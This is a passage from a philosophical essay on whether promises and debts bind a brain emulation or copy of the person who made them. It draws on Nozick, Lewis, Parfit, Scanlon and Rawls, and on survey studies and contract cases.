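The lender might still have a claim on Mara's estate, as he would if she had died in the ordinary way. The student is worse off, because the estate can't provide an examiner for the thesis.

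Critics of these theories appeal to the principle that whether one thing is the same as another should depend only on those two things and the links between them. Nozick rejected this principle. Some facts about a person depend on other people, since a man can stop being the tallest person in the room because someone else walks in. But having borrowed money doesn't seem to be that kind of fact. Events in Lima should make no difference to whether the Oslo copy signed for the loan.

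Nozick's theory gives the same result when two copies tie, but a small head start might break the tie, although he thought the winner must beat its rivals decisively. If an hour were enough, the Oslo copy would owe everything because its technician started work earlier. The original's death could also change who owes what. Suppose Mara lives for ten years alongside a single emulation and then dies. If we apply the rule afresh at each moment, the emulation may become her closest continuer when she dies, and it would then owe her remaining debts, though it owed none of them the day before.

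Nozick also denied that there is one correct measure of closeness. He held that the weight each person gives to body, memory, character and so on helps to determine who she is, so two people in the same situation could give different answers and both be right. This view may appeal to someone wondering what to hope for before an operation, but it is less attractive to a lender. If Mara has always identified with her body, her emulation is not her and the lender loses his money, whereas an otherwise identical borrower who identified with her memories would leave a copy that owed him the full debt.

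### How many people signed?

Lewis's theory avoids this problem because a second copy adds a debtor and never removes one. The drawback is that the number of people who signed in March depends on what a laboratory does in June. One person signed if the laboratory makes no copies, but a thousand did if it makes a thousand, even though a witness would have seen only one woman sign.

Lewis answered that we can count people the way we count roads. If a man who has trouble walking asks how many roads he must cross, and two roads share the stretch in front of him, the sensible answer is one. We can likewise count people in March by the stages present in March, and say that there was one borrower. On this method, later events don't change the number of people in the chair.

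It is also normal for later events to affect how we can describe earlier ones. A woman who gave birth in 1946 may have given birth to a future president, though nobody in the delivery room could have known it. Perhaps it is true in the same harmless way that two people signed in March.

But promises make this harder to accept. A promisee would normally expect to know whom he has a claim against. The lender assessed one borrower, with one salary and one credit history. If Lewis is right, he also made an agreement with someone who would one day live on a server in Lima, and neither of them had any way of knowing. (Whether he could collect the money twice is a question about how several debtors share a debt.)

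Stage theory gives a simpler count. There was one stage in the chair, so one person signed, whatever the laboratory did later. Sider regarded this as an advantage over Lewis's view, though he conceded that counting stages doesn't work in every case. Someone who asks how many people have worked in an office over the past year doesn't want the number of momentary stages, and Sider allowed that in such cases we may be counting whole series of stages.

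A stage theorist says that Mara is bound on Saturday because she made a promise on Monday, and that she made it by having a counterpart who was making it then. On this view, everyone who has made a promise made it in this way, so a copy with the right kind of link to Monday's Mara has promised in the same sense as she has. Some people object that a stage can't keep a promise because it won't last until Saturday, but this objection would apply to every promise anyone has ever made, not only to those of copies.

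But stage theory doesn't tell us which links are of the right kind. Hawley held that resemblance between stages is not enough to make up one lasting object, and that later stages must also depend on earlier ones in suitable ways. An emulation depends on Mara's brain through a scanner, and the lender and the copy disagree about whether that kind of dependence is suitable. Tierney, Howard and colleagues, in *How Many of Us are There?*, quote Sider's suggestion that ordinary thought contains two concepts of a lasting person, neither of which is the official one. If so, the copy signed according to one concept but not the other. Stage theory shows only that two copies could both have made Mara's promise without contradiction.

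### "I was her, but she won't be me"

If the copy is Mara, then Mara is the copy, so it seems that the copy *was* Mara only if Mara *will be* the copy. Sider (2018), in *Asymmetric personal identity*, argues instead that a later person may have been me even though I will not be that person.

Sider's opening example adapts James Thurber's Walter Mitty, a dull suburban man who daydreams of being a hero. In Sider's version, Mitty always dreams of being the same caped crime-fighter, and each night a crime-fighter really does get out of his bed. Nighttime Mitty can remember the daytime life, but the suburban man can't remember the nights. So Nighttime Mitty has good reason to say that he was the suburban man this afternoon, while the suburban man has much less reason to say that he will be fighting crime tonight. Relations like memory and anticipation have a direction, and Sider thinks they can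 support a claim of identity from one side but not the other.

Temporal counterpart theory allows this, though it makes little sense if a person is one continuing thing. "Mara will be in Lima" is true if some future counterpart of Mara is in Lima. "The copy signed in March" is true if some past counterpart of the copy signed in March. Counterparthood need not run both ways, just as you may be my best friend although I am not yours. Lewis's theory doesn't allow this asymmetry, because two stages either belong to the same person or they don't.

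Copying a living person seems to fit the pattern. On the evening before the scan, Mara expects to wake up in her own bed, and she would be surprised to learn that she should also plan for a life on a server. In the morning the copy looks back and finds only Mara's past, so if it was anybody yesterday, it was her. Perhaps, then, the copy was Mara before the scan, even though Mara does not become the copy afterward.

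If that is right, it could matter a great deal for promises. Some concerns, such as fear of tomorrow's operation or the wish to save for old age, depend on who I *will be*. But a lender who asks for his money, or an injured colleague who asks for an apology, wants to know whether the person in front of him *was* the one who borrowed it or caused the injury. Mara could be right not to save for the copy's future, and the lender could still be right that the copy borrowed from him.

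However, a promise is also about the future. When Mara told the student "I will examine your thesis", she was saying what she herself would do. If the copy will not be Mara, an examination by the copy may not be what she promised. The copy might truthfully say that it made the promise, but that it promised Mara would examine the thesis. The loan is less affected, because the lender cares much more about receiving 90,000 than about who sends it.

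### What people say when someone divides

Philosophers often say that nobody could believe one person was in two places at once. Weaver and Turri tested this claim in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, using six online experiments with between 100 and 154 people in each. In the first, a man called Derek steps into a teletransporter on Earth, leaving his house there empty. For half the participants, a figure then steps out on Venus and hugs his wife. For the other half, a second figure also steps out on Mars at the same moment and hugs his mother.

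In the two-figure version, 70% of participants said the best description was that Derek hugged his wife and Derek hugged his mother. In a version where surgeons put half of his brain into each of two new bodies, 73% gave the matching answer. Most participants still said he was in both places when the two figures stayed apart for a week, or when one gained five pounds and the other lost five.

The results are less striking when the two figures stay apart, as the Oslo and Lima copies will. Only the first two experiments end this way, and when people had to tick every place where Derek was at the end, just 56% ticked both planets and 51% ticked both recovery rooms. In the last four experiments, the figures return to the teletransporter and a single man arrives on Earth, carrying both the things Derek had sent for. Parfit had suggested that a quick reunion is one reason to say that only one person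 was involved.

De Freitas and Rips doubted that people think of one person as two. They asked 350 people to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of them, and then asked, "who do you believe is you?" When the original was still alive and the story didn't describe the copy's point of view, 87% chose the original, 13% chose both and nobody chose the copy alone. More people identified with the copy when the story described waking up as the copy, and also when the scientists killed the original.

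In a further experiment, the scientists in the story killed the original and then revived it. The share choosing the copy alone fell from 32% to 16%. Among those who had first chosen the copy, 23% switched to the original and 41% switched to both. De Freitas and Rips read this as evidence that the candidates compete for a single place, much as in Nozick's theory. They acknowledge that the results only partly fit this reading, since so many people switched to "both".

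They also ran their own fission story. For half the participants, it added that both figures return in the evening to Derek's house, where his wife is getting ready for bed. When asked who is Derek, 62% said both figures, and when asked who can get into bed with his wife, 57% said both. The practical question made only a small difference, and "both" was still the most common answer.

The phrase "same person" is also ambiguous in the surveys. *One—But Not the Same* points out that we may doubt whether a man is the "same person" in old age as he was in boyhood, yet still treat him as one individual by calling him "he" throughout. So a respondent who says that the same person was on Mars and Venus may mean only that the two figures were exactly alike. Weaver and Turri reduced the risk of misreading such answers by also asking where Derek was.

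These studies mostly asked about identity or benefits, not debts. Woike and colleagues came close to asking about debts in two studies with 1,525 participants in total. Participants imagined a space-travel accident that would split them into two people, each of whom inherited some of their body, character, memories, friends and possessions. One group divided $100,000 of compensation between the two, and the other chose which of them should receive an indivisible inheritance. Memory had the largest effect on who got the inheritance, followed by character, while possessions had no clear effect. Many participants, though not most, identified with both people. The results suggest who participants thought should receive the original's money, but not who they thought should repay the original's debts.

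Tierney and colleagues did ask about something people owe, in this case punishment. They told some of their 182 participants that a person's core identity changes a great deal around the end of college, and told the others that it stays much the same. Participants then imagined being found out for cheating on an exam. Those told about change thought they deserved less punishment than those told about stability if the cheating had happened a year earlier, but not if it had happened a week earlier. The experiment wasn't about fission, but it suggests that people tie blame to psychological links, and an emulation would have many such links to the original.

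Other obligations seem to follow the body. Tierney and colleagues discuss David Shoemaker's example of a woman whose brain injury radically alters her mind. We still treat her as the owner of her car, the wife of her husband and the daughter of her parents. Presumably her bank would still expect her to repay her loan, even if she could no longer remember taking it out. Tierney and colleagues conclude that people use more than one standard of personal identity, depending on what is at stake, and argue that this is coherent. If they are right, Mara's emulation might deserve some blame for an exam Mara cheated in last year and still owe nothing on her loan.

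## Can psychological continuity carry a promise to someone who is not the promisor?

The lender could argue that Mara's emulation remembers borrowing his money, has her character and carries on with her plans, and that anyone so closely related to a borrower owes what the borrower owed. If he is right, he doesn't need to prove that the emulation is Mara, so he doesn't need a theory of identity.

Parfit (1984) gives him some support in *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit thinks that a person who undergoes fission is neither of the two resulting people, but that the original person's relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. This relation, which he calls *Relation R*, consists of psychological connectedness and continuity, and he thinks any cause of them will do. An emulation would therefore stand in Relation R to Mara whether or not it was Mara.

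However, this is a conclusion about self-concern. It helps settle which future people Mara has reason to care about in the way she cares about herself. The lender needs Relation R to carry an obligation, and Parfit was much more cautious about whether it does.

### What Lefty deserves

Parfit discusses punishment before he discusses promises. He calls the two people who would result from his own division Lefty and Righty, and asks whether Lefty would deserve punishment for crimes that Parfit committed before dividing.

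Someone who believes in souls, or in some other further fact about identity, could say no. Suppose the further fact makes Parfit Righty. Then someone other than Lefty committed Parfit's crimes, before Lefty existed. Still, if the crimes showed that Parfit was a homicidal maniac, Lefty would be one too. The authorities might then have good reason to lock him up to protect the public, but not because he deserved it.

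Parfit denies that there is any such further fact, which makes him what he calls a *Reductionist*. He describes two positions a Reductionist might take. According to the *Extreme Claim*, only the further fact could make anyone deserve punishment for a past crime, so nobody ever deserves it. According to the other position, psychological continuity is enough, so Lefty would deserve punishment as much as Righty. Parfit thinks that people can reasonably hold either position and that nobody has yet refuted either. He compares the dispute to the one over whether people can deserve punishment if the laws of nature determined everything they did.

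Parfit does take a position on degrees of connection. He imagines a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty. Few psychological links join the old man to the brawler, and Parfit thinks he may no longer deserve punishment. Parfit treats him rather like a sane accomplice to the young man's crime. Accomplices deserve more or less punishment depending on how far they were involved, and on this view the punishment people deserve for their own past crimes likewise depends on how closely connected they still are to the person who committed them.

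Parfit accepts that the crime was just as much the convict's, but thinks this is trivially true. A distant cousin is just as much a relative as a daughter, but it doesn't follow that they should get equal shares in a will.

### What happens to promises

Parfit's claims about commitments are similar to his claims about desert. He thinks that if personal identity involves no further fact, it is defensible either to claim or to deny that past commitments never bind anyone. He finds it plausible that a commitment becomes weaker as connectedness declines. He says defending these claims separately would be tedious, so his arguments about desert have to support the claims about commitments too.

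The Extreme Claim depends on a step that Robert Adams questions in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989). Parfit often reasons that if identity is less "deep" than we thought, we may care less about it. Adams finds this puzzling, because it isn't obvious what "deep" means or why metaphysical depth should affect practical importance. If Mara's student learned that people don't have souls, it would be strange for him to conclude that Mara needn't attend his examination.

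Either the promisor or the promisee may change over time. The promisee can easily protect himself against changes in his own character by asking for a promise of the form "I shall help you, and all of your later selves". People can promise to help others, such as the promisee's children, so they can also promise to help his later selves.

The promisor's side is more difficult. Suppose she says, "I, and all of my later selves, shall help you". Parfit notes the objection that she can commit only her present self. He thinks the objection has some force, because it resembles the plausible claim that a person can commit only herself.

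Parfit was writing about later selves within one life, but the objection is stronger for copies. Suppose the lender adds a clause to Mara's loan agreement saying that it binds "the borrower and any emulation of her". If she can commit only herself, the clause can't put the emulation in debt. It might still oblige Mara, for example, to refuse to let anyone copy her unless they set money aside for the loan. The lender could easily protect his own copies, since Mara can promise to repay them if he is gone.

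### The Russian's wife

Parfit's best-known example of a commitment that outlasts a self is about a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist.

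In middle age he asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise. A promisee can ordinarily release a promisor. But the wife might feel that she would be betraying the young man she married, and that the man in front of her can't release her.

Parfit rejects two simpler explanations of why the wife might still be bound after her husband tries to release her. If a smoker makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, you may ignore his later begging, but only because addiction clouds his judgement, and the Russian's judgement is clear. It also isn't enough that he asked her to ignore any later change of mind. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any contrary order, and then orders them to retreat, they should retreat. Parfit concludes that the wife can believe she is still committed only if she thinks that, in some sense, her husband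 is not the man she made the promise to. That young man can't release her, because to want to release her he would have to lose the ideals that made him who he was.

People could abuse this way of talking to escape their obligations. A man might say that his past self, not he, robbed the bank this morning. Parfit replies that others could more plausibly say "It was you". We have some choice about when to speak of a new self, but the choice can be insincere, and other people can often tell. Parfit thinks the wife is sincere because she can't choose whether the claim seems true to her.

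Mara's emulation is in a different position from the robber and the husband. At first it has the same ideals as the woman who signed the loan agreement, so it can't say that a change of heart has made it a new self. Its excuse is that it is a different being from Mara, which is hardly an evasion if she is still alive.

### A copy that is closer than the original

Parfit applied the idea of division to desert and the idea of degrees to commitments, but he didn't ask whether Lefty would have to keep promises made before the division. His own ideas lead to a surprising answer.

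Suppose Mara is forty when she signs a loan agreement, and that night a laboratory scans her brain without harming her. The technicians store the scan and first run it when Mara is eighty. She has forgotten most of the year she signed, and her opinions and ambitions have changed. The emulation wakes up remembering meeting the lender the day before.

Parfit observes that he is much more closely connected to himself tomorrow than to himself in forty years. For the same reason, the new emulation is much more closely connected to Mara when she signed than Mara is now. If a promise binds anyone psychologically connected to the promisor, and binds them more strongly the closer the connection, the emulation is more strongly bound than Mara. A lender who could demand payment from only one of them should then choose the emulation.

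The emulation won't keep this lead, because its links to the signing will weaken as it lives and changes. But a laboratory could restart the scan every morning, and then the lender would always have a debtor who remembered signing the day before. Even in an ordinary life, links to the past may not weaken steadily. Parfit noted in 1973 that old men can be closer to their childhood selves than to their youthful selves. If so, a promise that Mara made at ten might weaken throughout her twenties and become stronger again when she was old.

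Daniel Palmer's *Parfit, the Reductionist View, and Moral Commitment* raises a similar problem for promisees. Palmer imagines promising to look after a friend's money while she uses a teletransporter. The machine creates a perfect replica of her elsewhere but slightly damages the friend herself, and both women then ask for the money. If commitments follow Relation R, Palmer says, he should feel more strongly committed to the replica, because the replica has more in common with the woman he made the promise to than his friend now does.

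It seems obvious that he should give the money to his friend, and that Mara owes the lender at least as much as her emulation does. So anyone who uses Parfit's ideas to argue that promises bind copies has to explain why connectedness doesn't determine how strongly a promise binds someone.

### Owing a promise to a degree

Bernard Williams doubted that promises could come in degrees. In "Persons, Character and Morality", an essay in *Moral luck* (1981), he objects to the view of identity that Parfit held in 1973 and called the *Complex View*, that identity over time involves nothing more than continuities that are matters of degree. A lecture handout, *Critique of deontology and utilitarianism* (2023), summarises the objection. If you made a promise to someone, and the person now before you is continuous with the promisee only to a certain degree, you can't keep your promise to him to just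 that degree. Williams concluded that the Complex View would require too radical a change in our moral thinking, not that it was inconsistent.

Palmer makes a similar point about secrets. If he promises to keep a secret and then changes, he doesn't see what it could mean to be obliged only "to a certain degree" to keep it.

Some of Mara's promises do seem impossible to keep in part. She can't keep a quarter of a secret, and a quarter of an examination would be of little use to the student. Money can be divided, but it would be absurd to say that she owes the lender only a quarter of the debt, 22,500, once three quarters of her links to the borrower have gone.

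These examples show that *what* a person owes doesn't shrink as she changes. But Parfit's claim was about the *strength* of the commitment, which might mean how good a reason someone needs for breaking it. A trip to the hospital justifies missing a student's examination, while a sunny afternoon doesn't. It makes sense to say that a somewhat weaker excuse would be enough after forty years. Palmer himself accepts that some commitments are stronger than others, so he can't think talk of degrees is meaningless. But he denies that the passing of time and a change of character could by themselves reduce a promise's strength.

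He has a good argument for rejecting Parfit's view. People ask for promises largely because they expect the promisor to change. If you are sure that someone will still want to help you on Saturday, you hardly need her promise. On Parfit's view, the promise binds her most strongly when she makes it and is willing to help anyway, and it weakens as she changes, which is when you begin to need it.

Palmer illustrates this with an artist who is about to jump off a bridge. A rich investor stops him, offers to launch his career, and asks only that the artist help him if he is ever in need. Years later the artist is famous and the investor is living on the streets. Both men have changed enormously, but it would be disgraceful for the artist to say that two other people made the agreement.

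A defender of Parfit could keep Relation R while denying that it comes in degrees. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, argues that continuity, not connectedness, is the important part of Relation R. On his account, continuity doesn't come in degrees, since an unbroken chain of strong links either joins two people or doesn't. He asks us to imagine learning that we will develop Alzheimer's disease and that someone will then torture us. Few links would join us to the victim, but we would be as horrified as if we were going to stay well. He also gives the example of a young woman from a working-class family who knows that university will change her a great deal. It would be odd for her to discount the benefits because the person enjoying them will be less connected to her.

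Steuwer writes about prudence and fairness between people and doesn't try to settle how promises work. But if continuity carries promises, Palmer's artist is fully bound, because a chain of psychological connections joins him to the man on the bridge. The absurd result about the lender's letter also disappears, because Mara at eighty and the newly started emulation are both continuous with the woman who signed and so are equally bound.

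The trouble is that Mara and her copy are both bound. Steuwer argues that Parfit's views about identity leave moral theory as it was, and that a whole life remains the proper unit of concern. His argument depends partly on people not dividing. "For us", he writes, "personal identity perfectly coincides with psychological continuity." If a laboratory ran an emulation of Mara, identity and continuity would no longer coincide, and moral theory could no longer ignore the difference.

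Williams makes another point that works against the lender. According to the handout, he thought that people shouldn't take talk of future selves too seriously. Mara can identify another person first and then ask how similar the two of them are. She doesn't wonder about herself at eighty that way, by picking out some elderly woman and comparing herself with her. But we would have to think about an emulation as Mara thinks about other people. An engineer would point to the program running in Lima and then ask how like Mara it was. So talk of copies is not just a vivid way of describing one person's life, even if talk of "later selves" is.

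### Changed selves in court

Judges usually hold a person to an earlier agreement even if she has changed since making it. *Binding Future Selves* (Matsumura, 2014) explains that contract law looks at what the parties agreed when they made the contract, and that the person who signs can bind her later self. Some events, such as the destruction of something necessary for the contract, can excuse her, but generally not if she could have foreseen them. Regret does not excuse her, and feeling like a different person almost never does.

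Some American courts have departed from this in family disputes. In *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, a 2000 Massachusetts case, a married couple had frozen embryos for fertility treatment. The wife wrote on the clinic's consent forms that she should receive the embryos for implantation if the couple separated, and her husband signed the forms. When they divorced, he objected. The court found no binding agreement, and added that it would not have enforced even an unambiguous one that made someone a parent against his will.

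Matsumura calls the reasoning in such cases the *different selves rationale*, because the courts treat the person who agreed as legally different from the person who now objects. He thinks the reasoning is mistaken. The courts protect choices about parenthood because these are central to who someone is, but the husband's earlier choice was also about parenthood, so that reason can't explain why the later choice should win. He also sees no principled way to confine the rationale to families. If a change of self can cancel an agreement about embryos, it might also cancel an agreement about a loan, or make it unjust to punish people for old crimes.

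His positive argument appeals to *narrative identity*, the idea that a person unifies her life by understanding it as a continuing story. Making plans and sticking to them is part of that, so he thinks respect for persons usually counts in favour of holding people to their agreements.

This is evidence against the idea that promises fade with connectedness, since courts enforce most contracts without asking how much the debtor has changed. It is much weaker evidence about copies. In every case Matsumura describes, the husband or wife in court was the human being who had signed, and the only question was whether a change of mind could free them. Mara's emulation may not have changed its mind about anything. The lender would be asking a court to bind a new party because it is similar and closely related to the old one, and the rule that a signer binds her later self doesn't settle whether the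 court should.

### Promisors who forget

If the lender's new argument is right, psychological continuity should explain why promises bind in ordinary life. We can test this by asking whether a promisor who loses that continuity is still bound.

A promise binds a promisor even if she forgets making it. If Mara completely forgets the student's examination, she still has a duty, and when he reminds her she should apologise rather than argue that she has lost the memory. This doesn't yet refute the lender, because Mara has forgotten only one conversation and remains continuous with her earlier self in many other ways.

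Palmer describes a soldier who gives up a secret under severe torture. We wouldn't blame him for breaking his promise, and a follower of Parfit could explain this by saying that the torture had left him only weakly connected to the recruit who made it. But Palmer thinks other mitigating facts can explain such cases, and he seems to be right. If the soldier escaped, still badly damaged, and a journalist asked him about a second secret, he should refuse to answer. The torture excused what he said during it but didn't release him from the promise.

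The most serious test is a disease that ends psychological continuity entirely. Palmer thinks we normally wouldn't hold someone with Alzheimer's disease responsible for earlier commitments. Yet if Mara borrowed the money and then lost all her mental links to the past, the lender could still expect payment from her savings, so the obligation seems to survive without continuity.

The lender's opponent shouldn't rest too much on the dementia case. Debts also survive the borrower's death, and nobody infers that the corpse has an obligation. Perhaps the lender's claim is against Mara's money and not against the person in the hospital bed. The cases do show that blame and debt are separable, since it may make no sense to reproach Mara for not paying after an illness has destroyed her past mental life, yet the money is still due.

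### Borrowed memories and stolen scans

Now suppose a person has the psychological links but didn't make the promise. Steuwer describes a case where a hypnotist gives her audience images of an accident that, by coincidence, exactly match the experience of someone who was in an accident and has forgotten it. The accident didn't cause the images, so they aren't memories of it. If a hypnotist similarly gave a stranger called Tom a vivid impression of signing Mara's loan agreement, Tom would owe the lender nothing.

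Suppose surgeons transfer Mara's actual memory of signing into Tom's brain. Tom then has what philosophers call a *quasi-memory*. He seems to remember the signing from the inside, somebody did sign, and that experience caused his apparent memory in the right sort of way. But everything else in Tom's mind is his own, so he should say, "I can remember signing it, but it wasn't me." Remembering a promise is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for owing it, even when the memory has the right cause.

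The lender can accept this, since one borrowed memory is far from psychological continuity. He can add that if the surgeons replaced *all* of Tom's memories, plans and traits with Mara's, the result would be a copy of Mara in Tom's body, and the example would no longer be about a stranger. We can't use the example to decide whether a full copy is bound, because anyone unsure about emulations will be equally unsure about the copy in Tom's body.

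A better test is a copy that has all the psychological links but was made without Mara's permission. Suppose a burglar steals her scan and runs it. The emulation remembers borrowing the 90,000, but Mara still has the money. If continuity is sufficient to carry her promise, the burglar made the emulation a debtor by turning it on, and gave the lender an extra person to pursue. It is hard to believe that a burglar could do this.

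Mara's permission would not remove the difficulty, which the stolen scan only makes easier to see. If she can bind only herself, her agreement to the copying can't put the emulation in debt any more than the burglar's decision can.

Lefty didn't consent to the division either, and Parfit still thought it defensible that he deserved punishment. But desert and promising differ on exactly this point. People don't become guilty by agreeing to be guilty. They become promisors by agreeing to do something, and the value of promising depends on people being able to choose what they take on. So even if psychological continuity can carry guilt to someone who never committed the crime, we can't simply assume that it carries promises as well. (Whether the copy itself has to agree depends on why promises bind in the first place.)

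### Different relations for different concerns

David Shoemaker gives a general reason to expect differences like this one. In *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns* (2007), he argues that survival, responsibility, compensation and other concerns may each be related to identity in a very different way, whereas many writers look for a single relation that explains them all.

Shoemaker went further in a 2016 essay, quoted in Gurba's *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* (2023). He says that what matters is *ownership*, which takes several forms. For the pleasures and pains that someone can anticipate, the relevant relation may be something like strong psychological continuity. For responsibility, he says, continuity is "neither necessary nor sufficient". A person can share ownership of a group's act without being continuous with the group. Responsibility depends instead,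 roughly, on whether the person still has the parts of her mind that shaped her will when she acted.

If Shoemaker is right, promises need their own account, and we can't read it off from the cases about blame.

*The practical importance of personal identity* argues that we are specially concerned about ourselves, and responsible for what we do, because we normally control ourselves directly by willing. It therefore relies on a single relation, but that relation is control rather than continuity. If Mara decides on the evening of the scan to telephone the lender at nine, the emulation will wake up intending to do so, and her decision may move it just as it would have moved her. Nothing she decides after the scan will have this effect. So Mara might control the emulation through decisions she made before the scan, but it is unclear whether her promise also carries over, since she can hardly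 decide to repay a loan on behalf of a being she doesn't know about.

Marek Gurba thinks that Shoemaker separates identity from ethics too sharply. He argues that when someone decides what to do, she has to think of herself as "I", the one who will act. This is the same "I" that theories of identity are meant to trace through time, so identity can't be irrelevant to intention and responsibility. This seems especially plausible for promises, which people usually make in the first person. But he argues only that identity, together with other conditions, is enough to make someone responsible for a past act, not that it is required. So on his view Mara remains bound, but her emulation could be bound too.

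In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit asked whether a later self with only weak links to the promisor would be free of the promisor's commitments. He thought the Complex View made a "yes" more plausible, without entailing it. But he also thought that changes in our view of identity threatened the principle of commitment less than the principle of desert, perhaps because promising is a human convention.

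In the same paper he said that it perhaps makes sense to believe we inherit our parents' commitments, and that if so, we can certainly believe that later selves inherit those of earlier selves. He added that most of us don't think our children are bound by our promises. An emulation resembles both a later self and a child. It remembers signing the original's loan agreement, which a child would not, but like a child it may not have existed until after the money was spent.

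## Do the grounds of promising reach a copy that never promised?

Suppose the lender stops arguing from identity and continuity and accepts that Mara's emulation is someone new. The scan left Mara unharmed, so the next morning she wakes up in her own bed and the emulation wakes up on a server. Whether the lender has a claim against the emulation now depends on whether promises bind because people have a power over their own obligations, because promises create expectations, or because promising is a social practice. As before, the verdicts on copies are extensions of these theories, not claims their proponents made.

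### The power to bind oneself

A *normative power* is the ability to change what people owe each other by acting with the intention of doing so. According to the theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups under this name, Mara's signature created her debt directly, because she meant it to. David Hume found this mysterious and compared it to transubstantiation, the doctrine that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ when a priest says the right words.

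Modern defenders try to explain why people would have such a power. Joseph Raz argued that the power is valuable because it lets people cooperate and form relationships built on trust, and so gives them more control over their lives. David Owens puts more weight on what the promisee gains. If a friend promises you a lift home, you get the right to insist on it, and Owens thinks people often want that authority for its own sake, even when they were already sure of the lift.

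Raz's explanation counts against the lender. If Mara could bind her copies, she would gain control over lives that aren't hers, and each copy would lose control over its own. Owens's idea seems to help the lender more, since he would certainly like some authority over the emulation. But he would presumably like authority over Mara's rich brother too, and wanting authority isn't enough to give it to him in either case.

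Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, says that to promise is to communicate the intention of hereby taking on an obligation, while to command is to communicate the intention of hereby binding someone else. So if Mara's signature put her emulation in debt, it worked as a command to the emulation. But commands bind only people over whom the speaker has authority, as an officer does over her soldiers, and Mara has no more authority over her emulation than over her brother.

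The lender might reply that inherited debts would be useful, because banks would lend more cheaply to people who couldn't escape their loans by copying themselves. Kraus (2009), in *Personal Sovereignty and Normative Power Skepticism*, discusses an objection to this kind of reasoning that Donald Regan and Michael Pratt had raised against Raz: the fact that it would be good if something were binding doesn't show that it is. Kraus thinks he can defend promising from this objection because he starts from each person's right to live as she sees fit, "consistent with a like liberty for others", rather than from the good effects of promising. He argues that this right includes the right to take on obligations. The lender can't use the same defence, because the life he wants to control belongs to the emulation.

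Hugo Grotius reached a similar limit in the seventeenth century by comparing a promise to handing over property. He held that a promise gets its force from the promisor's power, "nor does it reach any farther". He was explaining why nobody can promise to do something inherently unlawful, but the comparison also applies to Mara, who can no more sign away the emulation's earnings than sell her neighbour's house. Owens is inclined to reject Grotius's limit on what people can promise to do, but that doesn't help the lender, because on Owens's definition a promise still binds only the person who makes it.

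Margaret Gilbert's theory leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. She holds that a promise is a *joint commitment*, which the promisor and promisee create together once each has openly expressed readiness to be committed. The emulation didn't exist when Mara signed, so it had expressed no such readiness.

### Who led the student to expect anything?

Thomas Scanlon doesn't appeal to a special power. He starts from a general duty not to manipulate people unfairly and derives from it what he calls Principle F, for fidelity. In the thesis example, Mara must examine the thesis unless she has some special justification or the student consents to her not doing it, provided that:

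1. She voluntarily and intentionally led him to expect that she would examine it.
2. She knew that he wanted to be assured of this.
3. She acted in order to assure him, and had good reason to believe that she had succeeded.
4. He knew that she had these intentions and beliefs.
5. She intended him to know this, and knew that he did.
6. He knew that she had this knowledge and intention.

Every condition concerns what happened between Mara and the student in the corridor. The emulation remembers assuring him but did not do it. Judith Jarvis Thomson's theory, which treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor, gives the same result, because only Mara issued an invitation.

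The emulation may not stay uncommitted for long. If the student says "See you on Thursday" during a video call and the emulation smiles and says "Of course", it commits itself by its own conduct, much as it might with the manager's confidential files.

Merely knowing that the student is relying on Mara doesn't commit the emulation. Lewinsohn's *By Convention Alone* (2023) gives the example of a babysitter who knows that the father who hired her will make plans with friends for the evening. If she doesn't turn up, she ruins their evening as well as his, but she promised only him. On Scanlon's principle, she isn't committed to the friends because she never acted in order to assure them.

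Critics have long objected that expectation theories are circular. A promisee expects the promisor to perform mainly because she is already obligated to, so her obligation can't come from his expectation. Scanlon's defenders may have an answer for ordinary promises, but the lender's argument is circular if he relies on what he expects from the emulation, since he expects it to pay only because he thinks it owes him the money.

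### What the rules could say

Hume thought that nobody could make a promise without a convention of promising. John Rawls later compared promising to baseball, in which nobody could hit a home run without the rules of the game. Under Rawls's rule of promising, anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless certain excuses apply. As it stands, this rule applies to Mara and not to the emulation, which never said the words. But people can change the rules of a practice, and they could adopt one under which the promisor's emulations are also to do X.

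Lewinsohn distinguishes two versions of the practice view, and only the stronger one lets such a rule bind the emulation directly. On the weaker version, conventions determine whether someone has made a promise, and moral principles independent of any convention determine what follows. On the stronger version, which Lewinsohn defends, conventions also help determine what promisors owe and to whom, within moral limits.

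Rawls thinks the rules of an institution oblige someone only if the institution is just and she has voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers. On its first morning, the emulation has accepted nothing. Suppose that in the afternoon it demands the advance that Mara's publisher promised her. It is now claiming the benefit of a promise made to Mara, so it could hardly object to a rule that makes it answer for the promises she made. An emulation that made no such claims would have a much better complaint.

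Such a rule would probably be unjust. Most people would think it unjust to make children repay their parents' loans, and an emulation, like a child, did not choose to exist.

On the other hand, a rule that frees copies would be easy to exploit. A borrower who thinks of her emulation as herself could spend the money, have her brain scanned destructively, and carry on without the debt. In a comment on *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, an essay by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel about conscious machines that restore themselves from backups, a reader similarly argues that if the restored copy has no liability, someone who doesn't mind being replaced can commit crimes freely. Binding only the copies that borrowers ordered for themselves would prevent this kind of evasion, but it would hold the emulation responsible for what the borrower did.

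People may not share a rule that would settle whether promises bind a copy. In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) asked 300 Americans about a woman called Jane who owes $2,000. In different versions, she has taken out a loan, promised the money to charity, or been fined for cheating on her taxes. After a car crash, doctors swap her brain with that of the other driver, Anne. Participants then decided how much the bank should take from Jane's old account and how much from Anne's. Of the 257 who didn't cancel the obligation, 50% took everything from Jane's old account, which was linked to her original body, and 21% took everything from Anne's, which was linked to the body that now had Jane's brain. The rest split it between the two. The kind of obligation made no clear difference. In a further study, lawyers, accountants and bankers were more inclined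 than others to say that the obligation followed the body.

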